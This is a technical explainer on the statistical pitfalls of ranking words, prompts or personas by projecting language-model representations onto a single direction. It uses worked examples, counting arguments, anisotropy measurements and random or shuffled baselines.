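# Meaningless Rankings from One-Dimensional Projections of Model Representations

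## What is a projection ranking?

A projection ranking orders items, usually words, prompts or personas, by a number computed for each one from a language model's internal vectors. The researcher picks a direction in the model's vector space, takes it to stand for a concept such as gender or truthfulness, and measures how far along it each item lies. A ranking of occupations, for example, might place some toward a "female" end and others toward a "male" end. Bias studies on word embeddings made the method familiar in the 2010s, and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, now apply it to large language models. The order alone cannot show that the model represents the concept, because the calculation produces an order for any direction.

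### Representations

A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model holds for a word, a text or a token (a word or piece of a word). In a static word embedding, each word has one fixed vector, which an algorithm learns from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied an embedding learned from Google News articles, which has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and terms. "Nurse" has the same 300 numbers in every sentence. Researchers look for meaning in the geometry of these vectors because words with similar meanings tend to have vectors that lie close together.

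A language model computes new vectors for every text. It gives each token a starting vector, and each of its layers adds to that vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the hidden state at a layer as the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention blocks (which carry information between tokens) and feed-forward blocks (which work on one token at a time) up to that layer. Because attention brings in information from other tokens, "nurse" gets a different vector in "the nurse left" than in "to nurse a grudge".

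This requires choices that a static embedding does not. Sadeghi and Becker use the vector for the last token of each text, taken a little under halfway up the model. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) averages the vectors for a text's tokens, at seven different depths. Each choice gives the same item a different vector, which may change its rank.

The reason to look at directions is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a feature as a direction in its vector space. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a single input has a position along thousands of such directions at once. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that a ranking requires the position along the direction to rise or fall steadily with the presence of the property. Otherwise, a higher rank does not mean more of the property, and producing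 the ranking does not test whether this requirement is met.

### Dot product, cosine and length

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (2, 5) · (3, 1) = 2×3 + 5×1 = 11. A direction is a vector of length 1, and an item's projection onto it is the dot product of the item's representation with that direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them.

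This example uses five words with invented positions in two dimensions. The diagonal (1, 1) has length √2, so a word's projection onto it is the sum of the word's two coordinates divided by about 1.41.

| Word | Vector | Projection on (1, 0) | Projection on (0, 1) | Projection on (1, 1) | Cosine with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 5) | 2 | 5 | 4.95 | 0.92 |
| teacher | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 1.00 |
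| pilot | (6, 4) | 6 | 4 | 7.07 | 0.98 |
| judge | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| poet | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | 0.95 |

The order along (1, 0) is pilot, judge, teacher, nurse, poet. The order along (0, 1) is nurse, pilot, teacher, poet, judge. The order along (1, 1) is pilot, nurse, teacher, judge, poet. The words have the same positions in all three cases, but "judge" comes second, last and fourth. Someone who called the horizontal axis "authority" would find the first list quite convincing, and someone who called the vertical axis "care" could make a fair case for ranking nurse first and judge last.

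The length of the direction never affects the order, since multiplying the direction by a positive number scales every projection equally. Adding the same vector to every item doesn't change the order either, because all projections shift by the same amount. The lengths of the items can change it, however, because they affect projection but not cosine. "Poet" points almost along the diagonal but is short, so it ranks last by projection and third by cosine, while "teacher", exactly on the diagonal, ranks third by projection and first by cosine. Projection and cosine must give the same order when all items have equal length, as in the embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who scaled every word vector to length 1. Hidden states generally have unequal lengths, so the choice between projection and cosine matters for them.

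Cosine is not automatically the safer choice. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed linear models of the kind that recommend films to users. Under one common training objective, rescaling the individual dimensions of the item vectors, with a matching change to the user vectors, leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the cosines between items. One such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them.

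Raw projections can't be compared between models either. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much hidden states vary per dimension within a class of texts and found about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A projection of 3 could therefore be enormous in the LLaMA model and negligible in the Gemma model.

### Four ways to choose a direction

The simplest way to choose a direction is to subtract one anchor word's vector from another's, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with "she" and "he" to rank occupations by gender. If two anchors lay at (4, 1) and (1, 4) in the example above, their difference would be (3, −3), which would rank judge first and nurse last among the five words. A direction built from a single pair also reflects every other difference between the two words, such as how common they are or what else they can mean.

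Averaging over many examples reduces the effect of such accidents. A difference-in-means direction is μ⁺ − μ⁻, the mean representation of one set of examples minus the mean of a contrasting set. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) built one from true and false statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) built one from a model's default persona and a few hundred role-played characters. The direction still includes any systematic difference between the two sets, including unintended ones.

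Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors spreads most, called the first principal component, without using labels. For the five words this is roughly (0.84, −0.54), which accounts for 59% of their spread. *Representation Engineering* (2023) applies the method to differences between paired representations, calls the first component the "reading vector", and scores new items by their dot product with it. The component's sign is arbitrary, so the researcher has to choose which end counts as high. The direction of largest spread also may not correspond to the concept. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements separate along the top two components in data designed to vary in little except truth. But when they read the vector at the last word instead of the closing punctuation, the top components sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending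 in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

The last of the four is a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight per dimension to predict a label. The weights form a vector, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, projects items onto it by dot product. But the weights are learned to separate the classes, and the vector need not point from one class towards the other. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, while within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A high second coordinate then suggests that noise has inflated the first, so a good classifier subtracts part of the second from the first. The best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees away from the difference in means, (1, 0). Two items with the same first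 coordinate but different second coordinates therefore get different ranks, even though the classes do not differ in the second coordinate.

Sadeghi and Becker use one formula, w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, to cover the two recipes and the range between them. Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how the representations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the formula ignores that variation. A very large λ gives the difference in means, and a small λ gives a probe that corrects for correlated noise.

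Probe weights also tend to be less reproducible than differences in means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on overlapping parts of the data and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions from separate halves of the data. In one model, agreement on English text was 0.86 for differences in means and 0.52 for probe weights. On Yoruba text, it was 0.11 and −0.02. A difference in means can therefore be almost entirely noise and still produce a complete ranking.

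### Scoring a ranking

AUROC measures how well a ranking separates two groups. It is the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. Suppose a survey classes pilot and judge as male-typed jobs (the positives) and the other three as not, which gives six positive-negative pairs. Along (1, 0), the positive word scores higher in all six, so the AUROC is 1. Along (1, 1), pilot scores above all three negatives but judge scores above only poet, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Along (0, 1), it is 2/6, or 0.33. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, and a lower value means that negatives tend to score above positives.

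Rank correlation compares two orders of the same items. Spearman's version ranges from −1, when one order reverses the other, to 1, when the orders are identical. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. The orders along (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ only in that judge and nurse swap second and fourth place, so Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 0.6. The correlation is 0.8 between (0, 1) and (1, 1), and 0 between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

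A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no real relation exists. Five items have 120 possible orders, and 8 of them correlate at 0.8 or more with any given order, so a correlation of 0.8 on five items has a p-value of 8/120, about 0.07. A permutation test computes a p-value by shuffling the labels and recomputing the score. Two "male-typed" labels can be assigned to five words in ten ways, and only one gives an AUROC of 1 along (1, 0), so that perfect separation has a p-value of 0.1. This is the lowest p-value the test can give for these words, so no ranking of them could reach the customary threshold of 0.05.

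Longer lists have too many possible shuffles to try them all, so researchers draw some at random. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the p-value is then (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b of the m shuffles score at least as well as the real labels. (If shuffles can repeat, this formula slightly overstates the p-value.) With 999 shuffles, the p-value is 0.005 if b = 4 and 0.001 if b = 0. The naive formula b/m gives zero when b = 0, which matters when someone runs many tests. In their genetics example, 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes would produce about 30 p-values of exactly zero under the naive formula, even if no gene had any effect. A researcher who tries many layers and directions could get false zeros in the same way.

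### Three claims that a ranking may support

The most modest claim is that the items differ along this direction. The table of values is enough to establish this for the items at hand, because their projections differ. A p-value can help judge whether the difference would recur with new sentences or a fresh sample.

Good separation does not justify the much stronger claim that the direction represents the named concept, as Klein shows with two lines of algebra. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the food. One score equals T, and another equals T + 0.5N. Under the second score, reviews that praise the service get 1 or 1.5 and the rest get 0 or 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, even though the second also depends on whether the review praises the food.

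The problem also appears in trained probes. Klein trained probes for service sentiment on reviews in which the verdicts on food and service agreed 90% of the time. Among the probes whose accuracy on a Qwen model was statistically equivalent to the best, changing only the sentiment about the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When the training data no longer linked the two, the shift for the most accurate probes fell to between 2% and 28%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because people made the edits, but language models judged which were clean enough to count and accepted only 41%. The drop after decorrelation is harder to dismiss, and it indicates that the probes had also learned whatever accompanied the concept in their training examples.

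The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction, meaning that an item's position along it affects what the model does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's proposal that a system represents information only if it uses that information to perform its task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe cannot establish such use, because the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished and the model never uses its output. Belinkov cites an experiment in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's representations.

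Evidence that a model uses a direction has to come from changing the representation and observing the output. Even then, the direction that best predicts a concept may be the wrong one for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's hidden state to alter its output. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was.

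## Why does any direction produce an ordering that looks meaningful?

In a space with many dimensions, every possible ordering of a short list has a direction that produces it, so a researcher who searches can always find one that fits. Even a random direction may sort items by something real, because language models place related items near each other and much of the variation among their vectors often lies along a few dimensions. Chance agreement is also common in short lists, and readers are quick to see patterns.

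### Counting the possible orders

As a direction turns through a full circle, the order of the five example words (nurse, teacher, pilot, judge and poet) changes only where two words tie. Two words tie when the direction is at right angles to the difference between their vectors. Nurse (2, 5) and teacher (3, 3) differ by (−1, 2), so they tie along (2, 1), where both have a dot product of 9. Each of the ten pairs ties at two opposite points of the circle, and these 20 ties cut the circle into 20 arcs with a different order in each. No direction in the plane produces the other 100 of the 120 orders. Teacher, for example, can never come first or last, because it lies inside the shape that the other four words form.

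Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, extended this count to any number of dimensions. His example was an art judge who scores n paintings on d attributes and ranks them by a weighted average. If Q(n, d) is the number of orders that some choice of weights can produce, then

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n·Q(n, d − 1),

starting from two orders for any two points and two orders for any points on a line. The second term counts the new ties. The added point can tie with each of the n old ones, and each such tie splits Q(n, d − 1) of the existing regions in two. By this formula, five words have 2 possible orders on a line, 20 in a plane, 72 in three dimensions and all 120 in four.

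The count assumes the points are in general position, meaning no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. It also drops when two pairs of points have parallel differences, because both pairs then tie in the same directions. The corners of a square have only eight orders, compared with twelve for four typical points in a plane. Such exact coincidences are unlikely in vectors with hundreds of measured decimals. *Ordering points by linear functionals* (2002) gives upper and lower bounds that hold for any arrangement.

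If n points are in general position and have at least n − 1 dimensions, projecting them onto a line can produce any of their n! orders. Subtracting one point, xₙ, from each of the others gives n − 1 differences, which are linearly independent because the points are in general position. For any target numbers t₁ to tₙ₋₁, the conditions w · (xᵢ − xₙ) = tᵢ are therefore n − 1 independent linear equations in the d coordinates of w, and they have a solution whenever d is at least n − 1. Along w, each xᵢ lies at tᵢ relative to xₙ, so choosing the targets sets the order of all n points. Rescaling w to unit length does not change that order.

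Three of the words are enough to show this in the plane. Suppose the order should be judge, nurse, pilot with equal gaps, so that nurse scores 1 more than pilot and judge scores 2 more. The direction w = (a, b) must then satisfy −4a + b = 1 and −a − 4b = 2, which gives a = −6/17 and b = −7/17. Multiplying w by 17 gives (−6, −7), and the dot products with it are −30 for judge, −47 for nurse and −64 for pilot, with a gap of 17 between neighbors.

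The method sets the spacing as well as the order, so it can produce a neat gap between two groups of items as easily as a neat order. Scatter plots have the same weakness. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a proof by Pires and Branco that, under the same condition on the number of dimensions, for any chosen picture of the points, some two-dimensional projection reproduces it up to stretching, slanting and shifting.

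Some direction in a 300-dimensional word embedding can therefore put 301 words in alphabetical order, and some direction in a 4,000-dimensional hidden state can do the same for 4,001 prompts. This matters most for linear probes. A probe trained on fewer items than it has dimensions can fit any labels, so only its performance on new items is informative. The counting argument alone doesn't undermine the direction obtained by subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", because that direction wasn't chosen for the order it produces. The argument does apply if a researcher tries many anchor pairs and keeps the pair whose order looks right.

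Statisticians know this problem from projection pursuit, the search for interesting projections of data, which in practice means projections that do not look like a bell curve. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) summarises what this search can find in pure noise. If the points vastly outnumber the dimensions, every projection is close to a bell curve. If the number of dimensions is high relative to the number of points, some projections of the noise depart from the bell curve, though only by a bounded amount. A few hundred prompts in a space of several thousand dimensions fall well within the second case, so a search will find such projections whether or not the data have any structure.

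### What a random direction picks up

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. If we rotate the space so that one of them is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other. That direction has length 1, so the squares of its d coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.058 in 300 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,000. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the full distribution of these angles, including the most extreme ones among many vectors. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) drew random low-dimensional subspaces in a model with roughly 4,000 dimensions and found an average angle of about 88.7 degrees between them.

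A random direction can produce an ordering that looks meaningful even though it has almost nothing to do with any concept. The ranking depends on the difference between two groups relative to the spread within each group. A random direction captures only about 1/√d of each, so the factor cancels.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, turns this into a formula. Let δ be the difference between the mean representations of two groups, Σ the covariance matrix within each group, and u a random direction. The gap between the group means along u is δ · u, and its average square is |δ|²/d, by the same argument as for the cosine. The variance within a group along u is uᵀΣu, which averages tr(Σ)/d, where the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances over all d dimensions. If d′ stands for the gap divided by the standard deviation within a group, then

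average of d′² ≈ |δ|²/tr(Σ).

The number of dimensions cancels out. To get an AUROC from d′, suppose that projections in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation s. The score of a random positive item minus the score of a random negative one then has mean d′s and standard deviation √2·s. The AUROC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero, which is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, if |δ|²/tr(Σ) is 0.0625, d′ is 0.25 and the AUROC is Φ(0.177), or about 0.57.

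The result depends heavily on how the variation is spread over the dimensions. Suppose that 4,000 dimensions all have the same variance and that two groups lie four standard deviations apart along one direction. The AUROC along that direction is 0.998. For a random direction, the ratio is 16/4,000, or 0.004, which gives an AUROC of 0.52. Real representations can be far from this equal-variance case. In Noël's data, on whether a prompt reads as a test of the model or as ordinary use, the ratio was 100 to 1,000 times larger than 1/d, which is roughly the value expected if the separation lay in a single direction. The two groups were synthetic multiple-choice questions and real user requests. They differ in format and vocabulary as well as in the intended concept, and any of these differences can contribute to δ.

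The formula predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 for random directions at a single layer, close to the 0.599 Noël observed. But it does not account for the results across models, where the ratio varied by a factor of 8.2 while the observed AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. Noël therefore treats the formula as an order-of-magnitude explanation, and notes that its assumption of equal spread in both groups is wrong for multiple-choice questions and free-form requests. It still explains how a direction with no connection to a concept can score above 0.5.

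Those scores ignore the sign of the direction, which matters when comparing them with other studies. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, and a random direction is equally likely to point either way, so the plain average over many random directions is 0.5 however well each one separates the groups. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) drew random directions at every layer of six models, scored them on 100 test-like and 100 ordinary prompts, and found AUROCs near 0.5 throughout. The average alone would prove little, but the scores also varied little over the ten draws, which suggests that random directions picked up much less there than in Noël's data, even though the concept was nearly the same.

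The formula predicts such differences between datasets. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how much of the variance in a model's hidden states lay along a direction trained to separate true from false statements. The share was about 1% or less on three tasks, but 17% on a fourth. For a rough estimate, assume that there are equal numbers of true and false statements, that the two groups differ only along this direction, and that this difference accounts for all the variance along it. A 1% share then gives a ratio of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.56 for a typical random direction, while a 17% share gives a ratio of 0.82 and an AUROC of 0.74. An AUROC of 0.7 could therefore be a good result on a dataset with a 1% share, but below what a typical random direction gives on one with a 17% share.

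### Anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of representations to share a few dominant directions instead of spreading evenly. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured it in 21 language models from five families by computing the cosine between random pairs of hidden states, using sentences in ten languages. The average cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers they examined. It would be close to 0 if the vectors spread evenly around the origin.

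A high average cosine need not affect a projection ranking, because it can come from a large shift away from the origin that all the vectors share. Holmström and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the apparent anisotropy to such a shift. Adding (10, 10) to the vector for each of the five example words raises the cosine between nurse and judge from 0.37 to 0.95. As before, the shift leaves the order along every direction unchanged, but it can change a ranking by cosine.

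Concentrated variance is a more serious problem for projections than a high average cosine, and the two do not always occur together. Holmström and colleagues also counted how many principal components it took to cover 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 and Qwen3-8B needed two, although both had an average cosine of 0.99. All the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models needed only two components at the layer measured, whether their hidden states had 1,024 dimensions or 5,120.

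In such a layer, a random direction has a small cosine with every component, but the two dominant components vary so much more than the rest that they account for nearly all the variation in the projection. If the items on a list vary in the same way, their order depends almost entirely on their positions in the plane of those two components. By Cover's formula, projecting n items from a plane onto a line can produce only n(n − 1) orders, which for ten items is 90 of the 3,628,800 possible orders. The remaining 2% of the variance can swap items that nearly tie, but two researchers studying unrelated concepts in this layer could still easily publish similar rankings and each find them plausible.

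Milder concentration of variance has the same effect, but more weakly. On the three tasks where the truth direction held so little variance, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found a perpendicular direction that held between 28% and 36%. If one direction holds 36% of the variance and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of others, the projections onto two random directions have a typical (root mean square) correlation of about 0.26, positive or negative. With 4,000 dimensions of equal variance, it would be 0.016.

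Even a carefully built direction can produce a ranking that mostly reflects something other than the intended concept. For example, a direction might have a cosine of 0.98 with the concept and 0.2 with a dominant dimension whose standard deviation is ten times the concept's. If the concept has a variance of 1, the dominant dimension contributes (0.2 × 10)² = 4 to the variance of the projection and the concept contributes 0.98² ≈ 0.96, so about 80% of the variance comes from the dominant dimension.

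Anisotropy does not guarantee that a random direction will track any particular concept. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a text at the layers where two components held almost all the variance. The probes performed at chance when given only those two components, but reached 96% to 99% accuracy when given everything else. A random projection at these layers would mainly reflect the dominant components and so would contain little information about language. In Noël's formula, the dominant components add a great deal to tr(Σ) and nothing to δ. Concentrated variance makes random rankings resemble one another, but they resemble a human expectation only if the dominant components happen to carry something related to it.

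### Short lists and many layers

Even a ranking unrelated to a concept will often agree with an expected order if the list is short. Spearman's correlation between a fixed order of n items and a random one has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five items, 0.33 for ten and 0.1 for 101. This is the earlier result about random cosines in another form, because an order is a vector in n − 1 dimensions after subtracting the average rank, and the correlation between two orders is the cosine between their vectors. On a list of ten occupations, a random order reaches a correlation of at least 0.5 about 7% of the time, or about 14% if the researcher may also reverse the direction.

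AUROC behaves the same way. Random rankings of five male-typed and five female-typed words have an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.19. With 100 items in each group, the standard deviation is 0.04.

A list also provides less evidence when its words are closely related. Suppose ten occupations form five close pairs, such as doctor and surgeon, and the members of each pair are always adjacent in both the model's ranking and the expected one. The list then provides little more information than five separate items would, and the standard deviation of the correlation is again close to 0.5. Lists of occupations or personas probably have this problem to some degree, because related words have similar vectors.

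Each layer of a language model gives its own ranking, so a researcher has many chances to find an agreement. For ten items, a random order has a 5% chance of a correlation beyond about 0.65 in either direction. If a researcher keeps the best of 20 independent rankings, the chance rises to 64%. Layers are not independent, because each adds to the output of the one before, so the effective number of attempts can be smaller than the number of layers. Noël estimated this effective number for models from an earlier study and got values from 4.0 to 44.5. The chance of at least one correlation beyond 0.65 is 19% for 4 independent attempts and 90% for 44.5. Trying several anchor sets or ways of averaging tokens raises this chance further, unless the researcher corrects for the number of attempts.

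### People find patterns along random directions

Readers usually look at the ends of a ranking rather than the whole. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* cites a 1984 result by Diaconis and Freedman that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are roughly bell-shaped. A few items at each end therefore stand out because they lie far from the rest, which crowd together in the middle. Two older studies, one on images and one on text, examined what people see in the items at the end.

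*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) studied networks that classify images. Researchers at the time often interpreted a single unit (one coordinate of a network's internal vector) by looking at the images that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random directions, selecting the images with the largest projections. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those along another shared a rounded stroke at the top. Random directions in AlexNet, trained on photographs, also gave sets of images that seemed to belong together. The paper concluded that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units, and that the information lay in the space as a whole.

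Szegedy and colleagues judged this by eye and gave no counts or comparison with randomly chosen images. Later evidence contradicts their conclusion about units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) studied a layer of 256 units from an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They compared where each unit was most active with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, many of them marked pixel by pixel. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its active regions overlapped enough with the concept's. They then applied a random rotation to the layer, which replaces each unit with a random combination of units but keeps all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

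The rotation had almost no effect on what the network could learn from the layer. After retraining the later layers, accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. The top images for some of the random combinations still looked highly consistent. However, the top of a ranking can look right even when the rest does not. For a supposed detector of heads, the top images were convincing, but the overlap with labelled heads across the whole dataset was lower than for the original unit.

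Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* and added the comparison with random samples that Szegedy and colleagues had left out. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a 2018 language model, and represented each sentence as 768 numbers. They chose neurons (single coordinates) and random directions, and took the ten sentences with the largest projections onto each. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each of these sets and in random sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether a set was top-ranked or random.

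| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 | 2 |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 |
| Random sample | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 | 11 |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The low figure for random samples shows that this was not mainly imagination, and that the top sentences for a random direction did have something in common. But this does not mean the direction represents what they share. For one neuron, the pattern changed with the dataset. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions all asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and cases. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

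Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction falls in or near a cluster, and the top ten sentences there resemble each other. As evidence, they found that the top sentences were more often about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours when annotators had seen a pattern (an overlap score of 0.026, compared with 0.010 when they had not). The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the same direction ends in a different cluster in each.

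A few unusual sentences strengthened the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences that lay farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a rap lyric appeared in the top ten of 56 different neurons. The illusion remained after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so unusual sentences don't fully explain it. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per set and another found 0.56, so some of the patterns probably depended on the annotator.

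The same study found that some directions do have a stable meaning. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent from the bottom fifth of the neuron's ranking to the top fifth. Chance would produce 1.7% in any one dataset. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. This is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets, but most trends in one dataset did not carry over to the rest.

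Similar results have appeared with larger, newer models than BERT and with automated readers. A sparse autoencoder learns tens of thousands of directions, called features, and represents each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B with versions kept partly random. One language model described each feature based on the texts that activated it most, and a second used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. Ordinary features scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Features constrained to stay near a random starting direction scored 0.88.

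The second figure is less striking than it sounds because "near" meant a cosine of at least 0.8, which still allows a component of 0.6 in some other, learned direction. Two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02, so a component of 0.6 can reflect substantial learning. In a stricter and more informative test, Korznikov and colleagues used fixed random directions to determine which texts activate each feature, and about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7.

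Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether a single feature could identify a concept such as sentiment or a news topic. For each concept, they picked the feature whose activation differed most between positive and negative examples. Accuracy was 0.70 for the ordinary version, 0.70 when the directions used to rebuild the hidden state were random, and 0.65 when the directions that determine activation were random. They attribute the random versions' good scores to the large number of features, since some of the tens of thousands will match a concept by chance.

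## How is a result compared with random and shuffled directions?

To judge an AUROC of 0.8, a researcher needs to know what scores a direction unrelated to the concept would get. To build this null baseline, the researcher breaks the link between direction and concept, recomputes the score, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. If many of these null scores are as good as the real one, the real score is no evidence that the direction represents the concept. There are several ways to break the link, and the same result can beat one baseline but not another.

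### Five baselines

| Baseline | What the researcher randomises | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random directions | The direction, with no reference to the data | Almost any direction separates the groups this well |
| Covariance-matched directions | The direction, but favouring dimensions in which the data vary most | Pointing along the dominant dimensions is enough |
| Directions rebuilt from shuffled labels | The labels of the examples that define the direction | The recipe gives this score from these examples whatever their labels |
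| Random word or persona sets | The anchor words or personas | Any contrast between sets of this kind would do as well |
| Shuffled item labels | The labels of the ranked items | The ranking matches the labels by luck |

An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. Researchers draw one by sampling each coordinate from a standard normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length. *SteerCheck* (2026), which examines baselines for steering experiments, calls this a geometric null because it preserves only the scale of the data.

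Covariance-matched directions account for anisotropy. If z is an isotropic draw and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, then Σ^½z tends to point towards the dimensions with the most variance. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) achieves the same effect by simulating two hidden states with matching covariance and subtracting one from the other. *SteerCheck* uses a simpler variant that picks directions at random among the top eight principal components.

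Isotropic and covariance-matched random directions can weight the same components very differently. Along an isotropic direction, a component with variance λ contributes to the spread of the projections in proportion to λ. Along a covariance-matched direction, the contribution is proportional to λ², because the direction also tends to align more with high-variance components. If one component has a variance of 36 and 64 others have a variance of 1 each, the large component accounts for about 36% of the spread along isotropic directions and about 95% along covariance-matched ones.

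To rebuild a direction from shuffled labels, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels "positive" and "negative" among the examples and repeats the whole procedure. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) kept the representations fixed, shuffled their scores, and reran its probes on the same 20 splits into training and test data. (A control task also assigns random labels, but uses them to measure how easily a probe fits arbitrary labels.) If the examples come in pairs, the researcher can randomly choose whether to swap the members of each pair. *SteerCheck* computes the resulting direction as v = (1/n)Σεᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the difference within pair i and each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

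Shuffling the labels of the ranked items does not change the direction. If the list is short, the researcher can try every order, as David and Fomin (2026) did with the days of the week in *Context Is King*. They told models that the days came in a new, scrambled order and measured the distances between the resulting representations of the days. Of all 5,040 possible orders, the one given in the prompt fitted these distances best. The score treated the week as a circle, so starting on another day or running backwards made no difference. That leaves 360 distinct arrangements and a p-value of 1/360, or about 0.003.

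The p-value formula for random shuffles applies to all of these baselines. With K null scores, it is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the real one)/(K + 1).

The added 1 counts the real result as one of the possible outcomes. For shuffled labels, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if all the shuffles are effectively different and none reproduces the real arrangement. Random draws from the 5,040 orders of the days of the week could break this condition, because 14 of those orders describe the same circle as the real order.

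### Averages hide the spread

The AUROCs of a direction and its reverse sum to 1, so random directions average 0.5 on any dataset, even if half of them score 0.95 and the other half 0.05. A study that reports only this average has not shown that its direction is unusual.

The spread of AUROCs across random directions is the informative quantity. A researcher can report the range that contains the middle 95% of these AUROCs, or measure each direction by |AUROC − 0.5|, its distance from no separation. For a two-sided p-value, the researcher counts the random directions that are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. If the researcher decided in advance which end of the ranking should be high, they can count only the random directions that score higher than the real one.

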